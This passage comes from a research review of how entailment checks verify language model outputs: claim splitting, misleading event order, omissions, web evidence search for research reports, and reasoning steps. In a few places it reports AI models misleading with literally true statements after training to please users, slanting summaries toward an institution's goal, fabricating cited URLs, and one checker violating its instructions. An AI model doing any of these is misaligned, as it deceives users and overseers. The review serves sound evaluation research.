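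The method also roughly matched GPT-5.5 in the other two fields, scoring 68.7 against 66.9 on machine learning and 67.5 against 67.8 on natural science. The uncertainty is large because those parts contain only 46 and 65 errors. Prompt wording also mattered a lot. On the machine learning comments, the NLP splitting prompt scored 60.8, while a prompt that asked for fewer premises scored 68.7. Song, Yan and colleagues say they had no development data for choosing between question wordings, so their choice of prompts may have benefited from the test comments.

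### Where the premises go wrong

Three annotators examined 50 false alarms from the NLP reviews and traced 29 of them, or 58%, to the splitting step. In these cases, a premise added something to the reviewer's comment, made it vaguer or applied it to the wrong thing. One comment mentioned evidence in a "paper", probably not the one under review. GPT-5.5 wrote "the paper", which made two of the premises false, and Jev correctly gave each a probability of 0.03. The annotators' agreement on the causes was only moderate (kappa 0.45), so the 58% is approximate. On the natural-science reviews, the checking step caused more false alarms than splitting did.

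Song, Yan and colleagues also varied the question they put to Jev. Asking in eight ways whether the paper contradicts a premise gave an AUROC of 67.6, compared with 63.1 for the original method of asking once whether the premise is true according to the paper. Under the original question, premises that the paper doesn't mention get lower scores, a known problem with merging neutral and contradicted claims. Each extra premise adds another chance for this to lower the minimum score.

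When comments are checked one at a time, even the best scores are in the sixties, closer to guessing than to a perfect ranking. Explicit statements are much easier to check. On 452 premises that people had written out from machine learning reviews, Jev scored 83.8 and GPT-5.5 scored 81.2. Unreliable labels may explain some of the gap, since the annotators questioned the expert's label in 20 of the 50 missed errors they examined.

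Splitting saved money only when comments were checked one at a time, as a writing assistant would check them. Checking one comment cost 2.2 cents with GPT-5.5 and 1.1 cents with PremiseCheck, or about half a cent when GPT-5.5 wrote the premises without reasoning first. Once a review is finished, however, GPT-5.5 can read the paper once and judge all the comments together. Doing this without reasoning, it scored 67.8 at 8% of its original cost, while PremiseCheck scored 69.0 at 20%, and the difference in scores was not significant. Averaging the two systems' rankings gave 71.5, which suggests that they make partly different mistakes.

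Song, Yan and colleagues also simulated how a person might use the scores. Errors made up 4.8% of all comments and were two to three times as common among the 5% that PremiseCheck ranked most suspicious, so roughly 85% to 90% of the flagged comments were still correct. Among papers with at least one error, the three most suspicious comments included an error in 40% of papers when ranked by batched PremiseCheck and in 29% when ranked by batched GPT-5.5. Each flag also includes the premise that Jev rated as doubtful, so the reader knows which statement to look up.

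### When splitting is worth it

Splitting helps most when a passage makes several statements and the checker is reliable only on one at a time. If the passage is left whole, the checker may accept all of it on evidence for only part. In an error analysis, *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* found that its checker often did this with composite claims.

For splitting to help, the evidence also has to match each smaller claim. In *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026), splitting raised F1 by 0.06 on one dataset when each smaller claim had its own evidence. When every claim had the same evidence, the benefit disappeared, and on another dataset macro F1 fell by 0.07. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence, even where it doesn't improve the entailment check.

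The splitter must also stay close to the text. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that dividing numerical claims into yes-or-no questions lowered accuracy, mainly because some of the questions led the model toward side issues. Good splits are possible, at least in a narrow field. *VetScore* (2026) inspected 120 splits of answers about veterinary medicine and found problems in 11, and correcting them changed the scores very little. But *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, found no criterion in the literature under which splitting a claim preserves its truth.

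A strict checker like MiniCheck can do better on the unsplit text when one rejected claim means the whole text is rejected. Splitting usually helps little when a strong model is judging a single sentence against a known source, and it costs more to run. It may still be worth the cost when someone has to find and correct the error.

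## Can a text mislead when each of its claims is supported?

A text can mislead even if its source supports every claim in it, because readers also draw conclusions from how the claims fit together. Suppose a source reports four events in the order they happened:

1. Visitor numbers at the library fell.
2. The council cut the library's budget.
3. The director resigned.
4. The library shortened its opening hours.

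In a source, a library's visitor numbers fell, the council cut its budget, and then the director resigned and the library shortened its opening hours. A summary puts the last two events first: "The director resigned. The library shortened its opening hours. Visitor numbers fell. The council cut the library's budget." Readers usually assume that a story follows the order of events, so they will probably conclude that the shorter hours drove visitors away.

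A checker that takes one sentence at a time finds each of the four sentences verbatim in the source, so every score is high, as are the mean and the minimum. The checker in *HalluTree* (Oomen, Orshansky and colleagues, 2025) accepts a summary only if every checkable claim in it passes, and it would probably accept this one.

Splitting a text can remove connections other than order. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, imagine a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, and only the "because" is wrong. A contrast can also mislead. "The mayor promised to help, but the council paid for the repairs" suggests that the mayor did nothing, even if the mayor arranged the payment.

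Some methods try to keep such connections. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* prompts the model to list causes, time sequences and contrasts before it splits a sentence. Liu and colleagues attach details such as time, cause and sequence to each extracted fact, so the checker judges them together. *Integrating Causal Reasoning into Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) compares the cause and effect in a claim with those in the evidence. These methods work best when the text states the connection, and the library summary contains no "because" or "after" to extract.

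### True events in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test set of texts that mislead even though each of their claims is supported. In the paper's opening example, Mike is violent toward Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. The misleading version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence.

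GPT-4o-mini divided each of 1,303 accurate summaries of television episodes and literary works into events, and a program shuffled the events. GPT-4o-mini then wrote a new text one event at a time, following an instruction to present each new event as happening after everything already in the text. It often failed to keep the false order when it received the whole shuffled list at once.

The difficulty depends on the share of event pairs that are in the wrong order. The library summary reverses four of its six pairs, or 67%. MontageLie's easiest texts reverse 80% to 90% of the pairs, and the subtlest reverse 5% to 15%. In a story with ten events, the subtlest texts reverse three to six of the 45 pairs. Annotators read 50 texts at each level and judged that at least 96% changed the meaning of the original and at least 98% left the events intact.

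The table shows how well several checkers distinguished the accurate summaries from the reordered ones. The figures are AUROC percentages, so guessing would give 50.

| Checker | What it judges at once | Easiest | Subtlest | Average of four levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 68.8 | 58.6 | 64.2 |
| Qwen3 32B | Whole text | 65.8 | 59.2 | 63.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Whole text | 61.1 | 54.4 | 58.7 |
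| AlignScore | One sentence | 56.5 | 56.3 | 56.6 |
| SummaC, convolutional | One sentence | 56.5 | 55.7 | 55.9 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | One sentence | 51.1 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | One short fact | 50.9 | 49.7 | 50.5 |

The four checkers that judge one piece at a time do about equally well on the easiest and the subtlest texts. If they were detecting the false order, their scores should fall as fewer events are moved. Their small advantage over guessing probably comes from wording changes GPT-4o-mini made when it rewrote the summaries. ROUGE, which only counts shared words and phrases, also scores about 54 at every level.

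Zheng and colleagues' checker, DoveScore, sorts the claims in a text into descriptions and events. It checks each claim against the source, checks whether the events are in the right order, and combines the results into a weighted percentage. Its average AUROC is 65.3, more than 8 points above AlignScore. *Do Retrieval Ranking Models Capture Event Order?* (2026) uses a similar procedure to label documents. A language model checks each statement in a timeline by entailment and then compares the order of the supported events.

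### Judges that read the whole text

One reply is that the text doesn't need to be split, since a judge that reads all of it can see the order of events. Results on MontageLie partly support this. GPT-4o-mini scored 64.2 when it read whole summaries, but almost 14 points lower (50.5) when FActScore gave it one fact at a time. DoveScore beats the whole-text judge by only about 1 point, and on the subtlest texts its score of 57.9 is slightly below those of both GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3 32B.

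But the whole-text judges did badly too. Even on the easiest texts, where most of the story runs backward, GPT-4o-mini ranked a reordered summary above an accurate one almost a third of the time.

More capable models would probably score higher. Qwen3's average score rose from 50.9 with 1.7 billion parameters to 63.5 with 32 billion, and all the judges tested are small or old by the standards of late 2026. They also received a general prompt about consistency, and a direct question about the order of events might have helped. The test therefore shows that access to the whole text was not enough for these models, but it is weak evidence about the best current ones.

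### Two people with one name

A text can also mislead by combining supported claims about different things as if they were about the same one. Chiang and Lee asked language models to write biographies from five retrieved Wikipedia passages. Llama 2 13B wrote that Dick Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but it had combined the birth date of a swimmer with the death date of an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it doesn't match any real person.

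The dataset for measuring this problem contains 500 names, each shared by an average of 4.6 people on Wikipedia. D-FActScore, a modified version of FActScore, groups the facts that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. The table shows average scores for 100 biographies from each model.

| Model | FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, by people | D-FActScore, automatic |
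|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3 | 92.1 | 96.3 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9 | 83.2 | 88.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8 | 78.4 | 86.4 |

Llama scores higher than Tulu on the first measure but lower on the second. Chiang and Lee found that Llama often copied sentences from the passages, which makes each fact easy to support, while Tulu was better at distinguishing between the people. The automatic version ranks the three models correctly, but it misses some cases where a text mixes people up, and its scores are 4 to 8 points too high.

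These gaps don't show how common merged biographies are in ordinary use, because Chiang and Lee chose names that make the mistake likely. Even the 2023 version of ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for people who shared a name.

Later work has mostly tried to add the missing identity to each claim. *Molecular Facts* (2024) tests this on biographies with ambiguous names, adding details such as a person's occupation, location or period. Without such details, the checker reached the right verdict from the right person's page for 77.5% of supported claims but only 22.4% of unsupported ones.

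Adding identifying details to a claim works only if they come from the text under review. "Dick Hanley, the swimmer, died in 1970" is a false claim that a checker can reject. If the rewriting model uses outside knowledge and produces "Dick Hanley, of American football, died in 1970", it corrects the error before the claim reaches the checker.

### Important facts that the text leaves out

A support score doesn't fall when a text leaves out an important fact, because there is no claim to check. A doctor's note that omits a patient's drug allergy can still pass a check of every claim it makes.

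In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether prompted judges notice such gaps. They started with notes they had checked against transcripts of medical consultations, then removed a fact in 293 cases and added or changed one in 202. Eight versions of a judge scored each damaged note and its original. The judges gave the damaged note the lower score 79% to 94% of the time when a fact had been added or changed, but only 50% to 63% when one was missing. Ties count as half, so guessing would give 50%.

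It helps to reverse the check by having a model list the facts in the source and then look for each one in the output. For the entailment check, the output becomes the source text and each fact from the original source becomes a claim. Fox and colleagues built a system that does this in separate steps and found a single prompt that does it in one step. In practice a judge has only one note and no intact version to compare it with, so the table shows how often each method flagged a single note.

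| Method | Notes with a missing fact | Intact notes |
|---|---|---|
| Judge asked for a yes-or-no verdict on support and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| Judge asked eight times for a score on both | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| Reverse check in separate steps | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| Reverse check in one prompt | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The reverse checks are better at telling the two kinds of note apart, but they still miss most omissions. The comparison also favored them in some ways. Fox and colleagues, whose lead author works at the evaluation company Composo, set the cut-offs for the reverse checks after seeing results. The single reverse-check prompt also allowed reasoning before the answer, while the ordinary judges had to answer immediately. Without that reasoning, the reverse-check prompt was barely better than guessing at ranking a note with a missing fact below its original.

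*AbsenceBench* (2025) found a similar weakness outside medicine. Models were poor at identifying what someone had removed from a document, but marking the gaps helped substantially. The paper attributes this to the attention mechanism, which links each word to other relevant words and has nothing to link to where text is missing.

The hardest part of a reverse check is deciding what the output had to include, because a good summary leaves out most of its source. Fox and colleagues tried a simple version that looked for about 62 facts per consultation, and it flagged 98.7% of the intact notes. Notes written by clinicians were no better as a standard, since all 98 that the researchers examined differed from the transcript in some material way.

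A model can rank the facts by importance, but models disagree about the ranking. When two leading models graded the same medical details, their agreement was close to chance (kappa 0.18). With a written rubric, agreement was 0.66, although that comparison used a different pair of models and more items. A rubric has to suit the kind of text and its readers, so one written for medical notes would be little use for company accounts.

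Some general measures, such as SAFE and VeriScore, avoid choosing which facts a text must include. They give a text full marks for coverage once it has a target number of supported facts. Liu and colleagues leave coverage out of their score because choosing either a target number or a list of required facts is subjective.

The source may also lack the fact that would show the text is misleading. *AuditFraudBench* (2026) describes company reports that attribute rising revenue to customer demand and don't mention that the company recorded sales too early. Its annotators could tell these passages were misleading because they had evidence from enforcement cases. A checker with only the company's own records might have nothing to compare the report with.

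### Complete but slanted

A text can include every important fact and still give a slanted impression. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 model configurations on 160 invented decisions, such as whether to buy a financial product, each with three facts in favor and three against. The models summarized the facts once neutrally and once for an institution with a goal, such as increasing enrollment. They were not told to hide or soften anything.

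Models given an institution's goal still included about 99% of both the favorable and the unfavorable facts, but they put a favorable fact before an unfavorable one about 11 percentage points more often. Their wording also shifted toward the goal in all 12 configurations. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". A check for support would pass that phrase, and a reverse check would find the number.

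The cases were invented, and a small language model judged the wording. A summary written to promote something is also unsurprising. The result matters for checking because the entailment test, run in either direction, would not reveal the difference between the two summaries.

Models can also slant a text without being assigned a goal. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied "paltering", or misleading people with literally true statements. One model described an investment fund's strong past returns but left out its high risks. Two small Llama models paltered more often, and more harmfully, after being trained to please users.

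Liang and colleagues used a language model to label paltering and other misleading language. The model agreed with the majority of human raters in 70% to 90% of cases, depending on the category, but the raters often disagreed with one another, scoring only 0.03 to 0.18 on an agreement scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. When at least 80% of the raters gave the same answer, the model always gave that answer too.

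## How does evidence search affect the verdict on research reports?

Deep research agents are AI systems that search the web many times and write long reports with citations. A checker that reviews such a report against the wider world has no fixed source, so it must search for evidence itself. Its verdict depends both on what the search returns and on how accurately it judges entailment.

### Query, snippets, verdict, repeat

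Suppose a report claims that repairing the town library cost 80,000 euros. VeriScore uses the extracted claim as its search query, as *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes. SAFE has a language model write the query and can search several times before deciding. Both normally read only the snippets on the results page. One snippet might be "The town library reopened on Monday, six weeks after a flood closed it", which leaves out the cost. A language model compares the claim with the snippets and gives a verdict, and the pipeline moves on to the next claim.

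Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *FaStfact* that these snippets averaged 24 words, while the web pages behind the search results averaged 7,054.

*FIRE* (2024) combines the search and the verdict in one loop. At each step the model either gives a verdict or writes another query, so it searches only when its confidence is low. In the paper's own tests, this was slightly more accurate than earlier methods and cut search costs by a factor of 16.5. However, when the model gives a verdict from memory without searching, there is no source to inspect, so it isn't an entailment verdict.

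### When finding nothing counts against a claim

The snippet about the reopening doesn't settle what the repairs cost, so a careful judge should call the claim inconclusive. But VeriScore's score counts only supported claims, and SAFE's judge has no separate label for inconclusive ones. Both therefore treat the claim as if the newspaper had contradicted it. The evidence may not exist, but the query may also have missed it, the snippet may have cut it off, or the page may have been behind a paywall.

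Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepResearchEval*, distinguished missing evidence from contradiction. They collected 900 reports from nine commercial research systems in the second half of 2025. An agent running on GPT-5-mini picked out statements with checkable details, such as numbers and dates, searched the web for evidence on each statement, and labeled it right, wrong or unknown. "Unknown" was more common than "wrong" for all nine systems.

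The published score is the share of statements labeled right, so every unknown lowers it. Perplexity's reports averaged 61 statements, of which 36 were right, 9 wrong and 16 unknown, for a score of 59%. If all the unknowns were true, the score would be 85%. For Manus, the highest-scoring system, the same change would raise the score from 82% to 96%. About half the gap between the two systems therefore depends on statements the agent couldn't settle.

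Wang and colleagues conclude that weakly grounded claims are a bigger risk than outright errors. They may be right, but they can't tell from their data whether a claim is weak or the search failed to find its evidence. Their comparison with human experts can't settle this either, because it treated "wrong" and "unknown" as one category. The agent and the experts agreed on 73% of 80 statements. A person using GPT-5.2 then reviewed 20 of the disagreements and sided with the agent in 14, although a reviewer with AI help may be inclined to agree with another AI.

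A checker can also report that evidence is missing when it has that evidence. Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?*, gave a 9-billion-parameter model small collections of passages that annotators had already selected. A single search found complete evidence for 226 of the 228 claims that had any. Yet the system answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that the annotators had labeled supported or refuted, even though the model had received complete evidence for 33 of them.

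In 15 of the 33, the model did not reach a verdict. In the other 18, it reached one that the system's validation rules then overturned. One of these claims was that Labor Day can't honor workers' contributions. The model correctly concluded in its reasoning that the evidence refuted this, but it wrote "supported" in the verdict field. Because that verdict had no supporting passage, a rule changed it to "not enough information".

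### Supported by the citation or by the literature

Checking a claim against the page that the report cites takes less work than a new search, but it only tests whether that page supports the claim. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) discusses the claim that ADHD medication doesn't raise the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults. One paper's abstract supports it, while newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. The claim therefore passes when checked against the abstract but may fail when checked against the wider literature. That failure would be debatable, because the newer evidence covers conditions such as high blood pressure as well as acute events.

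A citation check can also reject a true claim that a fresh search would accept. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026) describes a report that correctly gave the price of a company takeover as $35 billion but cited a web page that had never existed. A fresh search would confirm the price without detecting the invented reference.

Estimates of how often citations support their claims vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) quotes 78% for OpenAI's research agent and 94% for Claude with search. It also reports that 3% to 13% of cited URLs are fabricated. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) quotes 40% to 80% from another benchmark.

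Different judging rules probably explain part of the spread. *DR$^{3}$-Eval* (2026) prompts its judge to accept a statement if the source has relevant content for any part of it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) prompts its judge to class support as insufficient if it is weak or if the cited page returns only a "page not found" message.

*DEER* (2025) notes that citation checkers typically skip claims without citations, so leaving doubtful claims uncited could improve a report's score. DEER's checker searches the rest of the report for a citation that covers the uncited claim. This can't recover every source, because agents sometimes rely on pages they never cite. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found claims supported only by search results that the answer didn't cite.

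*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found no benchmark that examined a claim, its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source together. A later benchmark, *CompareDR* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), does much of this for selected claims. A language model assessed 360 reports on 40 tasks and requested a check when a doubtful claim could change its assessment. The checker first opened the links in the passage containing the claim, then ran a limited search if necessary.

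CompareDR's checker gives one verdict on whether the cited pages support the claim and another on whether all the evidence together supports it. Other sources can't improve a bad citation verdict, and a page that fails to load doesn't count as a contradiction.

These checks caught specific errors. One report described the temperatures used in a machine that removes alcohol from wine but cited a study of a different process, so its evidence score fell from 4 to 3 out of 5. They also raised a score from 4 to 5 when official software documentation confirmed a technical explanation.

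However, the checks did not improve the overall judgments. The model's preferences matched a human reviewer's for 69 of 80 pairs of reports, with or without the check results. This is a weak test of fact-checking, since a preference between two long reports depends on much besides accuracy. Wu and colleagues also found cases where the system lowered a score because a source was inaccessible, even though its instructions forbade this.

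### Search pipelines on specialist reports

Huang and colleagues' DeepFact-Bench tests checkers against the wider literature instead of a report's own citations. Its test set has 621 sentences from 15 research reports in five fields, including public health and control theory. A sentence counts as unsupported if any part of it lacks support. The researchers planted errors in 120 of the sentences. Of the other 501, 27% were unsupported as the research agents wrote them.

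All the checkers in this table used GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. Precision is the share of accepted claims that are supported, and recall is the share of supported claims that the checker accepts.

| Checker | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 52.5% | 71.9% | 37.0% | Negligible |
| Factcheck-GPT | 55.0% | 67.7% | 51.2% | Negligible |
| SAFE | 55.9% | 76.3% | 40.6% | Negligible |
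| FIRE | 58.5% | 69.2% | 58.3% | Negligible |
| SmolAgents | 68.8% | – | – | $0.62 |
| GPT Researcher | 69.1% | 66.7% | 98.9% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval, ten claims at a time | 76.3% | 76.4% | 89.0% | $0.21 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | 85.7% | 88.2% | $1.16 |

(The published precision and recall for SmolAgents don't fit its accuracy, so the table omits them.)

About 60% of the claims are supported, so a checker that accepted every claim would score about 60%, more than any of the first four pipelines. Their verdicts are still somewhat informative, because a claim that SAFE accepts is more likely to be supported than an average one. Their main fault is rejecting too many supported claims. Out of 100 typical test claims, SAFE would accept about 24 of the 60 supported ones and 8 of the 40 unsupported ones, so more than half of the claims it rejected would be supported.

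GPT Researcher and SmolAgents are open-source research agents that Huang and colleagues repurposed as checkers. GPT Researcher errs in the opposite direction from SAFE. It would accept 59 of the 60 supported claims but also about 30 of the 40 unsupported ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the agent counting material on a claim's topic as support for the claim.

DeepFact-Eval, their own verifier agent, works in several steps:

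1. It reads the whole report to work out what the claim means.
2. It writes up to five search queries from different angles.
3. A smaller model summarizes the full text of each document found.
4. The agent asks follow-up questions about details that the summaries may have left out.
5. If the evidence is still insufficient, it repeats the search once. It then gives a verdict with reasons.

Small NLI models can't explain the weak results of the four pipelines, since GPT-4.1 made the judgments in all of them. DeepFact-Eval reached 87.2% with GPT-5, and even with the open model Qwen3 32B it reached 72.5%, more than any of the other checkers achieved with GPT-4.1. How a checker searches and reads therefore matters a great deal on these reports.

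But part of the gap comes from how the researchers combined verdicts. The four pipelines checked small facts separately, and one rejected fact was enough to reject the sentence. If a pipeline had a 75% chance of accepting each supported fact, independently of the others, it would accept only 42% of fully supported three-fact sentences. DeepFact-Eval judged each sentence as a whole, and the study didn't separate this advantage from the effect of reading full documents.

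The cost of the best version limits its use. At $1.16 a claim, checking a report with 300 claims would cost about $350. Checking related claims in batches of ten would cut this to about $63 but lower accuracy by 7 points.

### Specialists working alone and with agents

Huang and colleagues also tested whether human experts can reliably check such reports. They recruited doctoral students to check reports in fields where they had published. About a quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and most of these contained a planted error. One error swapped the findings of two papers, and another changed a rate of one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300.

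Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They would have scored over 80% by rejecting every hidden claim, so they must have accepted many of the planted errors. The researchers designed these errors to be easy to overlook, so the 39% error rate may not hold for ordinary claims.

The researchers then used a procedure they call Audit-then-Score. An agent checks every claim, and when it disagrees with the current label, it submits its evidence. A specialist compares the agent's reasons with the existing ones and decides whether to change the label. The agent receives its score only after these revisions. Over three rounds with increasingly strong agents, accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, 85.3% and 90.9%.

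In the first round, the specialists corrected their own mistakes on 22.4% of the hidden claims after reading a correct verdict from the agent. They changed a correct label to match the agent's wrong verdict on only 2.8%, and kept their correct label despite a wrong verdict on another 13.3%. The specialist and the agent were both wrong on 11.2% of the claims, and none of those labels improved because the procedure prompts a review only when the two disagree.

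Some of the improvement may come from the extra time the specialists spent. The three audit rounds added about 50% to their original hours, and the study had no comparison group that rechecked its labels without an agent.

### An agent that helped revise its own test

DeepFact-Eval was the agent in the second and third rounds, first with GPT-4.1 and then with GPT-5, so its arguments shaped some of the labels that Huang and colleagues later used to score it. The four pipelines and GPT Researcher had no chance to challenge the labels.

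Several safeguards reduce this problem. The researchers set the answers to the hidden claims when they constructed those claims, so the answers did not come from any agent. The specialists made every decision in the three rounds, without knowing how good each agent was. A month later they gave the same verdict on 92.7% of the ordinary claims and confirmed 99.3% of the hidden ones. This repeat is weaker evidence than it seems, because they could again see the agents' verdicts and reasons.

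Huang and colleagues also tested DeepFact-Eval on older datasets that it had not helped label. Its verdicts matched 84.6% of the labels in SciFact and 82.0% in Factcheck-Bench, but only 55% in a sample from ExpertQA. When specialists reviewed 30 of the ExpertQA disagreements without seeing either verdict, they sided with the agent in 28. Like the label-cleaning work on ClearFacts, this review covered only disagreements, so it could raise the agent's measured accuracy but not lower it.

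The agent's role in the revisions probably inflates its lead somewhat. That is unlikely to explain its 27-point lead over SAFE, because a large share of the human-approved labels would have to be wrong in the agent's favor. The 14-point lead over GPT Researcher is less certain. With only 15 reports, its 95% interval runs from about 7 to 23 points, even before allowing for bias in the labels.

Huang and colleagues plan to let agents judge most future revisions and to bring in specialists once those revisions have changed more than 5% of the labels. The hidden claims will then matter more because they are the main check against agents approving one another's mistakes.

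### Reading whole pages or searching again

Wan and colleagues' checker, FaStfact, also uses more than search snippets. A language model first extracts the claims and judges each one from memory. If the model is confident, the checker accepts its verdict without searching. Otherwise, the checker downloads the pages in the search results, picks the passages that share the most distinctive words with the claim and has the model judge the claim against them.

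On 400 answers averaging 465 words, FaStfact's labels of supported, unsupported or irrelevant matched those of human annotators for 92.9% of claims. Its overall score for the answers was 0.780, close to the 0.792 based on human labels, while VeriScore's was 0.899 and SAFE's was 0.960.

SAFE's high score here doesn't show that it accepted too many claims, because FaStfact's score also depends on how many claims a checker extracts. The high score can therefore be consistent with SAFE's many false alarms on DeepFact-Bench. FaStfact's own average closely matches the annotators' partly because its errors largely canceled out. It scored biographies too high (0.677 against the annotators' 0.522) and open-ended answers too low (0.774 against 0.889).

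The questions were also more general than those in DeepFact-Bench, so a model's memory is more useful. *EAVer* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 reached a macro F1 of 72.2 on FaStfact's benchmark without search, while a small model trained to search reached 74.1. Good results on this benchmark are therefore a poor measure of how well a checker finds evidence for obscure or recent claims.

The table shows what evidence each checker reads and how often its judgments agree with people's. The percentages don't show which checker is better, because the tests differ in difficulty and in what people judged.

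| Checker | Evidence it reads | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| FaStfact | Passages from full web pages, or nothing if the model is confident | 92.9% of claims in general answers |
| DeepResearchEval | Results of an agent's web search, for cited and uncited statements | 73% of 80 statements |
| CompareDR | The report's cited pages, then a limited search | 69 of 80 preferences between reports |
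| DeepFact-Eval | Summaries of full documents, plus answers to follow-up questions | 83.4% of 621 specialist claims |

Failing to find the right evidence makes fact checkers substantially less accurate. In *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?*, replacing the retrieved evidence with the annotators' own selection raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Pavlíček and colleagues found that their system's accuracy fell by 17 to 29 points when it had to search about 20 million Wikipedia passages or large web archives instead of the small collections.

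Searching more did not recover that loss. Pavlíček and colleagues tried procedures that judged whether the evidence was sufficient, planned questions in advance or let an agent choose its own searches. None clearly beat a single search. On DeepFact-Bench, a larger search budget raised GPT Researcher's cost per claim from $0.18 to $0.28, while its accuracy fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.3%.

DeepFact-Eval's advantage therefore probably comes more from its detailed questions about each document than from the number of searches. However, Pavlíček and colleagues used a small model, and a stronger one might write better follow-up queries and get more from the results.

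## Can entailment checks find errors in step-by-step reasoning?

Entailment checks can find some errors in step-by-step reasoning, but they also reject many sound steps. They treat each step a language model writes as a claim and test whether a source supports it. The verdict depends on what counts as the source, which can include the question, outside evidence and the model's own earlier steps, though those steps may be wrong.

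Checking only the final answer misses errors when a model reaches the right answer through wrong steps. *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Ling, Fang et al., 2023) gives an example about a six-sided die. The question is how much more likely a player is to roll a number above 3 than to roll two even numbers in a row. The right calculation is 50% minus 25%, which is 25%. ChatGPT got both probabilities wrong but still reached 25%, by calculating 1/3 minus 1/12.

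### A false second step

Suppose a flood damaged 1,200 library books. Volunteers can repair a quarter of them for free, and the library must replace the rest at 20 euros each from a budget of 20,000 euros. How much money will be left? A model answers in four steps:

| Step | What it uses | Does it follow? | Is it true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Volunteers can repair 300 books. | Question | Yes | Yes |
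| 2. The library must replace 800 books. | Question, step 1 | No | No, 900 |
| 3. The new books will cost 16,000 euros. | Question, step 2 | Yes | No, 18,000 |
| 4. The library will have 4,000 euros left. | Question, step 3 | Yes | No, 2,000 |

If the checker takes earlier steps as given, it rejects only step 2. Steps 3 and 4 pass because they follow from the false number, so the wrong final answer passes too.

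If the question is the only source, a perfect checker rejects steps 2, 3 and 4. But a real checker has to redo the whole calculation to judge the last step. It might reject even the correct version, "The library will have 2,000 euros left", since MiniCheck-7B did barely better than guessing on claims from school math problems.

If the checker records which premises each step uses, it doesn't have to choose between these two rules. Tracing back from the answer shows that step 4 depends on step 3, which depends on step 2. Step 2 doesn't follow from its own premises, so it is the first error. A later step that used only step 1 would still be sound, so the checker doesn't need to discard everything after the mistake.

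*Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) calls a mistake like step 2 a "native error" and steps 3 and 4 "accumulation errors", meaning valid steps with at least one wrong premise.

### Relevance, factual support and logic

The library example involves only calculation, but many chains also state facts about the world. Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, therefore had people apply separate tests to each step:

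- Does the step help to answer the question? An irrelevant step doesn't make the chain wrong.
- If the step states a fact, does a passage from Wikipedia support it?
- If the step draws a conclusion, does it follow from the question and the earlier steps, assuming that their facts are right?

In one example, a reasoning chain gives a wrong population for Texas, compares it with California's, and concludes that Texas has more people. The conclusion passes the logical test even though the first step fails the factual one.

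The resulting benchmark, REVEAL, contains 3,360 steps from 1,002 answers by three language models. At least one step lacked full factual support in 77.3% of the answers, and 18.5% of the answers contained a logical error. Jacovi and colleagues examined 40 unsupported steps and found that 21 were true.

The checkers had the opposite difficulty and did worse on logic than on facts. The table gives macro F1 scores.

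| Checker | Factual support | Logic |
|---|---|---|
| T5 NLI model from *TRUE* | 88.4 | 47.3 |
| PaLM 2, prompted | 85.9 | 77.6 |
| Flan-PaLM, prompted | 85.1 | 68.6 |
| GPT-3, prompted | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| Flan-UL2, prompted | 65.2 | 59.4 |

The NLI model was the best at checking factual support and the worst at checking logic, where a checker that accepted every step would have scored about 45. The NLI model rejected too many valid steps, while the prompted judges accepted too many invalid ones.

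All these models are old, but the difference between the two columns still matters for interpreting newer results. LLM-AggreFact takes only the factual-support labels from REVEAL, so the high score of Hobbs and Hinson's system on that part of the benchmark doesn't show that the system can check logic.

Jacovi and colleagues also compared judging a whole chain at once with judging each step and rejecting the chain if any step failed. The step-by-step method raised PaLM 2's macro F1 from 61.9 to 76.4, and the other three prompted judges gained 13 to 36 points. This strict rule had an advantage because about 80% of the chains in the test contained an error.

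The annotators also found the logical labels hard. Their agreement was only 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, even after training in three pilot rounds.

### Why ordinary reasoning confuses a plain check

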